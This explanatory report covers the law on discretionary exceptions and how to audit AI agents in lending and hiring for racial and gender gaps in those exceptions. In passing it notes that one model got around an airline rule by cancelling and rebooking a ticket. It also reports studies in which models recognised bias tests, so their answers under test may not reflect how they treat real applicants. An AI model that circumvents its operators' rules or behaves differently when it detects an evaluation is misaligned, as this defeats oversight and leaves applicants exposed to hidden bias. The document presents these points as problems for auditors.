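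Gaebler and colleagues did something similar with their reward model, which could score answers only on a fixed set of written criteria. One criterion recorded whether an answer treated similar people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefited, so the reward model had no direct way to learn a preference for the stereotype. Even when the researchers altered more of the labels, the share of stereotypical recommendations barely changed.

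A bank could use this approach for exceptions by scoring each file on factors such as how far the applicant missed the cutoff, what caused the low score and whether the applicant had paid on time before. It would still have to check how much the model relied on each factor, because Isley and colleagues warn that biased decisions can distort the weight of a legitimate one. If women more often have experience in public service and the people deciding are biased against women, the model may learn to undervalue public service. Like any written list of exceptions, these factors would also miss circumstances that nobody foresaw.

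## What anti-discrimination law asks of exceptions

American law rarely entitles anyone to an exception. A bank may refuse every applicant with a score below 580, and an employer may reject everyone who fails its test. But an organisation that does make exceptions can't choose who gets them based on race or sex. In *Hishon v. King & Spalding* (1984), a lawyer alleged that her firm had refused to make her a partner because she was a woman. The Supreme Court held that an employer can't discriminate in handing out a benefit, even one it would be free not to offer at all.

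That case arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 applies the same principle to lending. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article by a consumer advocacy group, ECOA covers loans to businesses as well as to consumers, so it would protect the business owner with a score of 579. Refusing a Black owner because of race would be disparate treatment, and the bank couldn't defend itself by citing a cutoff it had waived for a similar white owner.

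### The bank whose officers overrode credit scores

In 1999 the US government sued Deposit Guaranty National Bank, which operated in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, over exceptions of this kind. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint*, the bank scored about two-thirds of its applications for home improvement loans, but loan officers could override the scores in either direction. They often did, with poor records and little monitoring.

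From 1995 to 1997, the bank refused 32.0% of Black applicants and 8.9% of white ones. These rates prove little by themselves, because they include people with very different finances and some whom the bank never scored. The OCC found stronger evidence by comparing applicants for scored loans who were alike on the other factors the bank used. Among these applicants, Black applicants were at least three times as likely to be refused.

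The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* adds that Black applicants allegedly received more harsh overrides and fewer lenient ones than similar white applicants. The bank put $3 million into a compensation fund, based on an estimated $12,000 for each refused application, which implies about 250 refusals. The bank denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. Its new owner had already moved lending decisions to a central office, and the agreement barred it from restoring branch officers' discretion. The new procedures also limited the percentage of overrides and sent every refusal to a second reviewer.

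The government called the discrimination intentional, inferring intent from the pattern of decisions. Its complaint cites no racist remark or written policy. A case against a bank that uses an AI agent would probably also have to start with the pattern of decisions.

### Intent when a model decides

A disparate treatment claim normally requires proof of intent, but not of ill will. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a policy which openly treats women differently is disparate treatment even if the employer means to protect them. A bank that told its agent to consider applicants' race couldn't excuse itself by saying it meant well.

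The law is less clear when an agent infers race from a surname and nobody at the bank wanted it to. The applicant could cite *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that an employer violates Title VII if changing the employee's sex would have changed its decision, which is what a matched-pair test checks. But the bank could cite *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans that defined intent as acting because of the harm to a group, not merely despite knowing about it. A bank that trained its agent on past exceptions in good faith could argue that it never acted because of anyone's race. No American court seems to have settled which reasoning applies to a preference that a model picked up without anyone choosing it.

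Title VII protects white and male applicants too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that members of majority groups don't need extra evidence to bring a claim. If an employer used one of the models that preferred women and Black candidates in the tests by Wang and colleagues, a rejected white man could sue on the same terms as anyone else.

The closest thing to a case about a model trained on exceptions is Massachusetts's July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's models recommended whether to lend and at what rate. Its written policy required senior approval for exceptions, but until 2018 underwriters could override the models on their own, with no written guidance on when to do so and no standard way to record it. For example, an underwriter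 could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The state alleged that people with similar finances sometimes got different results, and that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate the underwriters' decisions.

Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million. It also agreed to test its lending models every year, put controls on overrides and document every discretionary decision. The state's racial claim concerned the use of the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. It didn't allege that the overrides favoured any race. Because the state relied on a consumer protection law against unfair practices, it could object to copying arbitrary decisions without proving that anyone had meant to discriminate.

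### Where disparate impact stands in December 2026

Disparate impact would avoid the problem of intent because it concerns the effects of a practice, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to abandon this kind of liability as far as the law allowed. According to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), applying the order at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, includes dropping lawsuits the agency had already filed. The EEOC announced in September 2025 that it would end its disparate-impact investigations, according to *Scott Letter to Chair Lucas*.

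In credit, the CFPB went further and changed its rules. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* says that a final rule published on 22 April 2026 takes the position, for the first time in nearly 50 years, that ECOA doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether judges will accept the CFPB's reading of the statute, so the rule may not survive in court.

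The CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). An agent that learned a preference from thousands of loan officers' decisions would rarely leave such evidence. Even the Deposit Guaranty case might not have met this standard, since the government relied on statistics.

In employment, the Justice Department issued an opinion in June 2026 that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Under the opinion, as Mondaq summarises it, aptitude tests and background checks would be presumed job-related, and employers would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, which tell employers how to justify a test that disadvantages one group. In July, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC aimed to issue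 the final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. It isn't clear whether the EEOC met that target.

The statutes are still in force. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so workers can sue even if the EEOC won't help them. In lending, Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws. If an agent's exceptions disadvantage one group, a mortgage applicant who loses out as a result therefore has a clearer claim than the business owner with a 579, who might have to rely on state law.

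States have kept using their disparate-impact rules. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* cites the Earnest settlement as a sign of this, and advises lenders to write down when staff may depart from a model's decision. Since January 2026, Illinois has also barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally.

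### Repairing a gap without creating another

Suppose a bank finds that its agent makes exceptions for white applicants more often than for Black applicants with equally good files. If the bank told the agent to be more lenient with Black applicants until the rates matched, two people with identical files could get different decisions because of their race, which is disparate treatment of the white applicant. For employment tests, Title VII expressly forbids employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex.

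The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black ones and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer can take such a step only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that employers may consider, before they use a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

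Lawyers disagree about how much room this leaves. The Justice Department argues that the EEOC's guidelines pushed employers into racial discrimination, because employers could avoid liability for unequal results by hiring with race in mind. Its opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. A group of former EEOC leaders replied that the *Ricci* majority had already resolved the supposed conflict between the two parts of Title VII and that employers can obey both, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

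The former officials describe the Court's decision more accurately, since a lone concurrence isn't binding. But the Court has since become more sceptical of decisions that take race into account, so the Justice Department's argument may better predict how the Court will rule next.

In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld voluntary plans that deliberately favoured Black workers and women in jobs where they were badly underrepresented. The EEOC voted to rescind its guidelines on such plans in June 2026. This doesn't overturn the two decisions (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026), but employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026).

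Lenders have even less room to make exceptions. ECOA lets them set up special programmes for economically disadvantaged groups, but NCLC says the new CFPB rule practically eliminates this option for for-profit lenders.

The safest repairs to an agent that makes exceptions apply one standard to everyone. A bank could train the agent on a list of relevant measures, as Isley and colleagues did with university applications, and use race only to test whether the racial gap has closed. This is consistent with *Ricci*'s discussion of designing a test in advance. A rejected applicant could still argue that the bank chose the new version for its racial results. But if the bank has measured a gap and kept the agent anyway, a later plaintiff can use the bank's test results against it.

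### Audits, explanations and human review

Some newer laws apply directly to automated decisions. They mostly entitle people to information or a review of the decision, and none sets a maximum exception gap.

| Law | When it applies | What it offers someone the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Since May 2018 | Human review of many fully automated decisions |
| New York City's hiring-tool law | Enforced since July 2023 | Notice that the employer uses a tool, and a public summary of its latest audit |
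| Colorado's automated-decision law | From 1 January 2027 | An explanation and, where commercially reasonable, human review |
| California's automated-decision rules | From 1 January 2027 | An opt-out or an appeal to a person, with some exemptions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 | An explanation of the system's role in the decision |

New York City requires a yearly independent audit of tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgment. The auditor compares how often the tool selects candidates of each sex, race and ethnicity. The comparison could easily miss unequal exceptions, because it also counts candidates who passed without one. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group pass the test. The agent then makes exceptions for 50 of the men who failed and 25 of the women. In total it selects 55% of men and 52.5% of women. These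 rates are nearly equal, even though men who failed were twice as likely as women who failed to get an exception.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the requirement that companies prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits, so it would apply to an agent that decides on food stamps but not to one that handles shirt returns. The company must explain a refusal within 30 days. If the person asks for human review, the reviewer must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the system, and must have the power to override it.

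This gives people a way to ask for an exception after an agent has turned them down, but only those who ask will get one. If members of one group are less likely to appeal, or if reviewers are more sympathetic to some applicants than others, the right to review could widen the gap between groups. The law also rules out using an automated system as a defence against a discrimination claim, and it divides fault between the company that built the system and the one that used it.

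A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay Colorado's start date. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended while the case continues. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the deadline as 1 January. Early enforcement will probably be light anyway. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which would leave out most bias that an agent learned by accident.

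California's rules apply only if a system substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a company falls outside them if a person understands the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A bank whose loan officers check the agent's work in this way would therefore have no duties to applicants under these rules, even if the officers were the source of the bias.

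European law comes closest to requiring that someone consider an exception. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract or has the person's explicit consent, but it must then let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that even calculating a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

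A European applicant with a score of 579 could therefore explain to a member of staff that the score fell in a downturn. The bank could still refuse. But if the reviewer were only allowed to confirm that 579 is less than 580, the applicant would hardly have a chance to contest the decision.

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on public benefits. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. Developers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee and override them. They will also have to examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. A developer that trained an agent on a bank's past exceptions would have to look for favouritism in the loan officers' decisions.

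## How to audit an agent that makes exceptions

Suppose 1,000 white business owners and 1,000 Black ones apply to a bank that uses an AI agent. In each group, 600 applicants meet the credit score cutoff and 400 fall below it. The agent approves everyone who meets the cutoff, then makes exceptions for 40 of the white applicants and 20 of the Black applicants below the cutoff. In total, it approves 640 white applicants and 620 Black applicants.

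An auditor might check these totals with the four-fifths test, under which a group's approval rate is suspicious if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The agent passes easily, because 62% is 0.97 of 64%. Yet among applicants who needed an exception, 10% of white applicants got one, compared with 5% of Black applicants. The agent could refuse every Black applicant below the cutoff, approve 150 of the 400 white ones and still pass, because the 600 Black applicants approved in total would be exactly 80% of the 750 white applicants approved.

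Auditors still use the test, although the EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines it comes from. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the same 0.80 threshold to automated decisions.

### Finding everyone who needed an exception

A better audit starts with a list of everyone the rule would reject, including people who never asked for an exception. For each person, the bank needs the score, the cutoff on that day, the decision and the reason for it. The OCC also has examiners ask who may override a score, how staff document overrides, and what help staff can give applicants to improve their figures. If an agent makes the decisions, the bank should also save the model version, the agent's instructions and any questions the agent asked the applicant.

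Some exceptions won't be recorded as exceptions. When Claude Opus 4.5 got around an airline's rule by cancelling a ticket and booking a new one, each step followed the policy. A lending agent could similarly accept an unusual document as proof of income, and the application would then meet the rule. The auditor therefore has to read a sample of ordinary approvals too.

Only some applicants below the cutoff are realistic candidates for an exception. The FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Examination Manual* (2025) describes how examiners can identify the marginal cases. Marginal refusals include people who narrowly missed the requirement cited in their refusal letter, or whom the bank refused over a rigid reading of minor paperwork rules. An applicant whose debts take up 50% of their income, against a guideline of 36%, may look hopeless at first but still be marginal if their savings could pay off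 enough debt to qualify. Marginal approvals include people for whom the bank relaxed a standard, skipped a step or helped to improve the application. If most of the marginal refusals are Black and most of the marginal approvals are white, the auditor has reason to examine those cases more closely.

### Building matched files

Real applicants differ in many ways at once, so the auditor also needs to run matched-pair tests with invented applications. One application might describe a bakery with good sales and an owner whose score is 579. The auditor would submit two copies, one with a white-sounding name and the other with a Black-sounding name.

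The auditor then varies how far the applicant misses the cutoff. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues used six levels of severity in each scenario, and the bank could do the same with scores from 579 down to 480. The auditor should also vary the applicant's excuse for the low score, using a local downturn, hospital bills, a forgotten payment or no excuse at all. That makes 24 combinations, and the auditor should write files for several different businesses in each. A few files with scores just above 580 would show whether the agent also rejects applicants who meet the cutoff.

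Some pairs should have two names from the same group. If the agent often changes its decision between two white-sounding names, a difference in its decisions between a white-sounding and a Black-sounding name may have little to do with race.

A language model can write the variants quickly, but *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that the model could add stereotypes, and recommends that people review a sample. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that the names they used to signal race in *AgentFairBench*, a set of fairness tests for hiring, lending and medical triage, also suggested social class. A difference in how an agent treats two names therefore can't be attributed to race alone.

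Morla and colleagues also let models request one more piece of information before deciding, and recorded how often the models did so for each group. A bank should record this too, because an agent that asks only some applicants why their score fell denies the others a chance to explain.

### Why names aren't enough

The result of an audit can reverse depending on how it signals the user's race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice in which the right answer never depended on race or gender. They signalled the user's race through a name, an earlier conversation, African American dialect or a direct statement.

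Three models and three kinds of advice make nine combinations. In eight of them, at least one signal indicated a clear advantage for Black users while another indicated a clear advantage for white users. The results for gender were just as inconsistent. An auditor who relied on one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about which group did better 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. (The majority isn't necessarily right, so these figures measure disagreement, not error.)

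Results from dialect tests differed from the majority most often, and results from name tests rarely did. One small open model, OLMo 2, never guessed that users who wrote in dialect were Black, but its answers changed more with dialect than the other models' answers did. The model seems to have responded to the wording itself. This matters for exceptions because applicants often request them in their own words, for example in a letter about missed payments. A bank that tested only names would miss any effect of how applicants write.

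The study tested advice to users rather than decisions about applicants, and many of the gaps were small. But the mortgage tests of GPT-4 Turbo support the same conclusion, since the gap was much larger when the file stated the applicant's race than when only a name signalled it. The bank should therefore test every signal that its real applications contain, such as names, addresses and dialect, and report the results separately. Otherwise, a 5-point advantage for white applicants from one signal and a 5-point advantage for Black applicants from another would average to zero.

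### Models that recognise the test

Models can often detect bias tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the requests concerned job applicants, credit applicants or emergency patients. The models rated a single file, answered yes or no, or ranked four files.

When the four files were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models ranked them equally every time. They also tied files that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what the request was for, they described 89% of both kinds of request as tests of fairness or bias. They may have tied the files because they recognised a test, or because the contents were the same. Either way, the ties are weak evidence of how the models would treat real applicants, though an auditor could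 easily take them as proof of fairness.

The researchers then disguised the test by mixing files of different quality. The models now described only 2% of the requests as bias tests. When a multiple-choice question included "a test of fairness" as an option, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of similar requests with no racial contrast. Apparently, the models chose that answer because the question suggested it.

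Vohra and Ravikiran found no demographic gap in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black and white applicants at rates 0.2 percentage points apart. An earlier study of charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but ranked some of them lower when comparing applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage, though their lending and triage rankings weren't precise enough to rule out a penalty as small as the one in the earlier study.

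Being listed first was worth 0.094 standard deviations to a candidate, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference by race or gender, although the study couldn't establish that the effect of list position was larger. These results are reassuring about ordinary decisions by current models, but they don't cover exceptions, because the prompts didn't state a rule that the models could make an exception to.

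Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly misread one of their own results. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to do about a third of a standard deviation worse. But the Black-sounding names in this part of the study happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under both names, the effect almost disappeared.

A bank can avoid most of these problems:

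- It should send the agent one file at a time, mixed in with ordinary files, through the same software and instructions that it uses for real applicants. The models never described single files as bias tests unless the question suggested it.
- If the agent does compare applicants, the auditor should rotate their order so that each group appears equally often in each position.
- Every application should appear equally often with each group's signals, including in any smaller set that the auditor analyses separately.
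- The auditor should plant a known gap, for example by changing some approvals of Black applicants to refusals, and check that the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran recovered a planted gap of 0.5 as 0.48, but they couldn't distinguish planted gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. This shows how small a gap the analysis can detect, though not whether the agent behaved differently because it recognised the test.

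### How many files the audit needs

Suppose the agent makes exceptions for 60% of white applicants and 55% of Black applicants with similar files. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of independent cases needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The 7.85 comes from the choice of 80% and 5%. The part in brackets measures how much individual decisions vary, and the 0.05 is the gap. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many cases. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% takes only about 385 cases per group. To detect a 5-point gap separately at each of six credit scores, the bank would need roughly 9,000 cases per group. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can do this calculation.

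The bank can't reach 1,530 by resending the same file. At temperature zero, the setting that turns off randomness, the agent gives nearly the same answer every time, so 1,000 runs of one file amount to one decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues sent GPT-4o each of their 60 versions 1,000 times at this setting. Their results show precisely how the model answered those versions, but not how it would answer other requests.

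With randomness turned on, repeated runs give a better estimate of how often the agent would approve that particular file, but not of how it would treat other files. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the result, but even unlimited sampling would cut it by only two-thirds. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the model's behaviour. The bank should run the audit at the same temperature as its live agent.

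Slightly different versions of one file have the same problem. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how Google's Gemini models flatter users, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Because responses to the same prompt resembled each other, they provided only about as much information as 1,716 independent responses. An auditor who put hundreds of names on a dozen applications would learn a lot about how the agent handles those applications, but much less about how it would handle a new one.

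Pairing saves far more work. When the auditor submits the same file under each name, the quality of the application can't explain a difference in decisions, and only pairs with different decisions reveal a gap. Suppose the agent approves only the white version in 8% of pairs and only the Black version in 3%. The gap is again 5 points, but the auditor needs only about 340 pairs, or 680 files instead of 3,060. The saving depends on how often the two decisions differ, which the bank can estimate from a small trial. *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2016) provides sample sizes for McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs.

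### Estimating the gap at each level

The auditor should calculate the gap separately at each level of severity, because an average can hide where it occurs. In this invented example, each score has the same number of applicants:

| Credit score | Exception rate, white applicants | Exception rate, Black applicants | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 565 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
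| 550 | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The average gap is 7.5 points, but an auditor who tested only applicants one point below the cutoff would find no gap, because the agent approves nearly all of them. The same is true of applicants with a score of 500, whom it always refuses.

Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. If an agent had no gap and the auditor ran 24 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 71%. The auditor can choose one main comparison before seeing any results, or use a standard correction for multiple tests.

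Comparing several groups can also make bias look larger than it is. Morla and colleagues tested six combinations of race and gender and compared the spread between the highest and lowest scores with the difference between two runs of the same file. In an early draft, the spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias. They later proved that it would be about 2.25 times as large even if names had no effect, because six random numbers usually spread out further than two. After they corrected the mistake, a few small effects remained in hiring, where white men received the lowest scores.

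### Whether the training caused the gap

A gap in the trained agent's decisions doesn't show that it learned the gap from people. The bank can't settle this by testing the original model, which refuses everyone and so has no gap to measure. The bank needs two other comparisons.

The bank can give the same matched files to the loan officers whose decisions trained the agent. Each officer should see only one version of a file, so that nobody notices the name has changed. At five minutes a file, 680 files would take about 57 hours of staff time. The bank would probably need more than 680, because different officers judge the two versions and some are stricter than others.

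The bank can also make a copy of the original model more lenient, without using any human examples, until it makes exceptions as often as the trained agent. It can instruct the copy to be flexible and adjust the wording until the rates match, or it can set a cutoff on the probability that the model assigns to "yes". A model that rejects both versions of a file might still assign "yes" a 6% chance for the white applicant and a 3% chance for the Black applicant. If the bank approved every file above 5%, only the white applicant would be approved, revealing a difference that the two rejections had hidden. The rates should match at each credit score as well as overall. Otherwise the copy might approve more hopeless cases and fewer near misses, which could change its racial gap.

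The three gaps together suggest where the problem came from:

| Loan officers' gap | Loosened copy's gap | Trained agent's gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 0 | 8 points | The agent learned the gap from the officers |
| 0 | 8 points | 8 points | The model already had the preference, and leniency exposed it |
| 0 | 0 | 8 points | Training created the gap, perhaps because the records left out something the officers knew |
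| 8 points | 8 points | 8 points | Either source could explain it |

In the last case, the bank could train another copy on the same decisions after randomly swapping names between applicants with similar files. This breaks the link between names and decisions but leaves everything else unchanged. If the new copy has no gap, the original agent probably learned its gap from that link. The bank would also need to swap any other details that reveal race, such as addresses.

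Real results will be less tidy than the table because each gap has its own margin of error. Detecting a 5-point difference between two gaps takes about twice as many pairs as detecting a single 5-point gap.

### Checking the agent's reasons

The auditor should also read the agent's reasons, but reading them one at a time isn't enough, because the agent could apply a genuine rule to only some people, as the Brisbane bus drivers did. The auditor has to count how often the agent gives each reason to each group, and then look for people it approved despite the same weakness.

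The FDIC has its examiners test a bank's explanation for a refusal by checking whether the bank treated similar applicants the same way. Suppose an agent refuses a Black owner because the business is only two years old. The explanation fails if the agent approved a similar white owner whose business is also two years old. In its manual, the FDIC also tells examiners to be sceptical when a bank cites a "gut feeling", and to ask what specific fact prompted it. A bank may say that a decision was a close call if two applicants had different strengths, but not if they were identical, as applicants in matched files are by design.

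The auditor can also change the fact the agent cited. If the agent still refuses the Black owner when the business is ten years old, the business's age probably wasn't the deciding factor.

### Monitoring live decisions

Invented files never cover everything that real applicants write, so the bank also has to monitor the agent after launch. Every month, the bank should compare groups by how often the agent makes exceptions, how often it asks for more information, and how often people complete their applications.

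The result depends on which differences between applicants the bank takes into account. Leaving out a relevant factor can create a false gap, as missing credit scores did in the mortgage studies, but adjusting for too many factors can hide a real one. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refused loans in minority neighbourhoods. An analyst who compared only people from the same neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because the lenders discriminated between neighbourhoods.

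A bank might blame a gap between groups on one branch being stricter than another. The FDIC's examiners then ask for evidence that each branch treated all groups alike and that both served similar proportions of minority applicants. Kentucky's bail judges would largely have met the first condition but not the second, because the judges who saw more Black defendants were harsher with everyone. The same question arises if a bank runs different versions of its agent in different places.

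People outside the bank can also test it, as the testers did on Brisbane's buses. In Warwick Business School's *That's not fare*, Redzo Mujcic suggests a national audit office to monitor and publicise cases of racial bias. Testers who contact a bank as customers would also deal with its website and staff, so they could find unequal help before the agent sees a file.

### What repayment can reveal

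Once borrowers have had time to repay, the bank can run an outcome test. If Black borrowers who received exceptions repaid more often than white borrowers who received them, the agent may have required stronger applications from Black applicants. The test avoids having to decide which factors to take into account, but it can give the wrong answer.

Suppose 200 white and 200 Black applicants fall below the cutoff, and the agent approves anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying:

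| Chance of repaying | White applicants | Black applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 20 | Approve |
| 75% | 40 | 40 | Approve |
| 50% | 80 | 140 | Refuse |

The agent holds both groups to the same standard. But about 88% of approved white applicants repay, compared with 82% of approved Black applicants, because more of the white applicants are far above the standard. An outcome test would wrongly suggest that the agent was harder on white applicants. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Using data from 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found that it can mislead researchers in practice.

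Gaebler and Goel (2024) propose a stricter test in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. It finds discrimination against a group only if the group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. In the example, white applicants repay more often but also receive exceptions more often (60% against 30%), so the test correctly finds no discrimination against them.

Gaebler and Goel prove that the test is right whenever the signals agree, provided that the share of applicants from one group steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repaying rises. In the table, the white share rises from 36% to 50% to 80%. The condition can fail if lenders find it easier to predict repayment for one group than for the other, but it held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches.

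The test can miss discrimination when the two signals disagree, and it needs a lot of data. To distinguish repayment rates of 82% and 88%, a bank would need about 550 exceptions in each group, and would then have to wait to see whether the loans were repaid. Exceptions such as a shirt return or a free bus ride have no repayment to measure. A bank should therefore use outcomes to check its matched-file tests, not to replace them.

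### Choosing a repair

How to fix the gap depends on what causes it. In the meantime, the bank can have its staff decide requests for exceptions, although it should monitor their decisions too.

Masking, which removes details that reveal the applicant's group, can help if the agent's decisions change with the applicant's name, but not if they change with the way applicants write. In that case, the bank could have another model turn each letter into a list of facts, so the agent never sees the original wording. The bank would have to check that the lists were equally complete for applicants who write in dialect.

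Instructing theagent not to be biased takes less work, and it removed the approval gap in the GPT-4 Turbo mortgage tests. But Morla and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and Marks in which such instructions worked in simplified hiring tests and stopped working when the researchers added realistic detail. The bank should test the instruction on full applications before relying on it.

Rewriting the criteria makes sense if most of the gap comes from one excuse. Suppose the agent accepts a local downturn as an excuse more often from white owners, because their letters tend to include sales figures. The bank could ask every applicant for sales records from before and during the downturn, and specify how large a drop in sales qualifies. This would also help applicants who didn't know that figures would strengthen their case.

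If the officers' own decisions had the gap, the bank needs new decisions to train the agent on. It could ask different officers to judge the old cases from files without names or other clues to race. If the loosened copy had the same gap, better training examples may not be enough, because the model probably had the preference before anyone trained it on exceptions.

Human review can help if the files lack information that a person could get by asking. The FDIC permits banks to review refusals a second time to check that they applied their standards consistently. But a bank that tells reviewers to apply different standards to a particular racial group gives examiners overt evidence of discrimination. The auditor should measure the gap in the final decisions, after human review, because reviewers may bring back a gap that the agent's own decisions no longer show.

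Repairing the agent does not help people it has already refused. The FDIC and the OCC have examiners ask whether the bank will offer credit to applicants it wrongly turned down, compensate them, and tell them about their legal rights. The bank could find many of these applicants by rerunning refused applications through the repaired agent.

### Testing whether the repair worked

After a repair, the bank should test the agent on new files, since the repair may work only on the files that revealed the gap. It should also repeat the test with every signal, because an agent that no longer responds to names may still respond to dialect.

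A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the gap has gone, because a small test would probably miss a remaining gap. The bank should decide in advance how large a gap it would tolerate, such as 2 points, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. If the repaired agent treats the two versions differently in 8% of pairs, without favouring either group, this takes about 1,700 pairs, five times the 340 that were enough to detect the original 5-point gap.

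*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly uses limits fixed in advance to check whether a model's behaviour has changed. It also compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and tests cases with a known difference. A bank can run both checks on its agent. If the method finds a gap between two identical copies, or misses one that the auditor planted, the auditor can't rely on its result for the repair.

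The bank also has to check that the agent still makes exceptions. An agent that refused everyone would have no gap, so it would pass a test that measured only the gap. The exception rate should stay close to what the bank intended, and the agent should still approve applicants who narrowly miss the cutoff more often than those who miss it by a lot.

The company that supplies the underlying model may update it, which could bring the gap back even if the bank changes nothing. The bank should therefore keep a set of matched files that it never uses for training, and run them through the agent again after every update.
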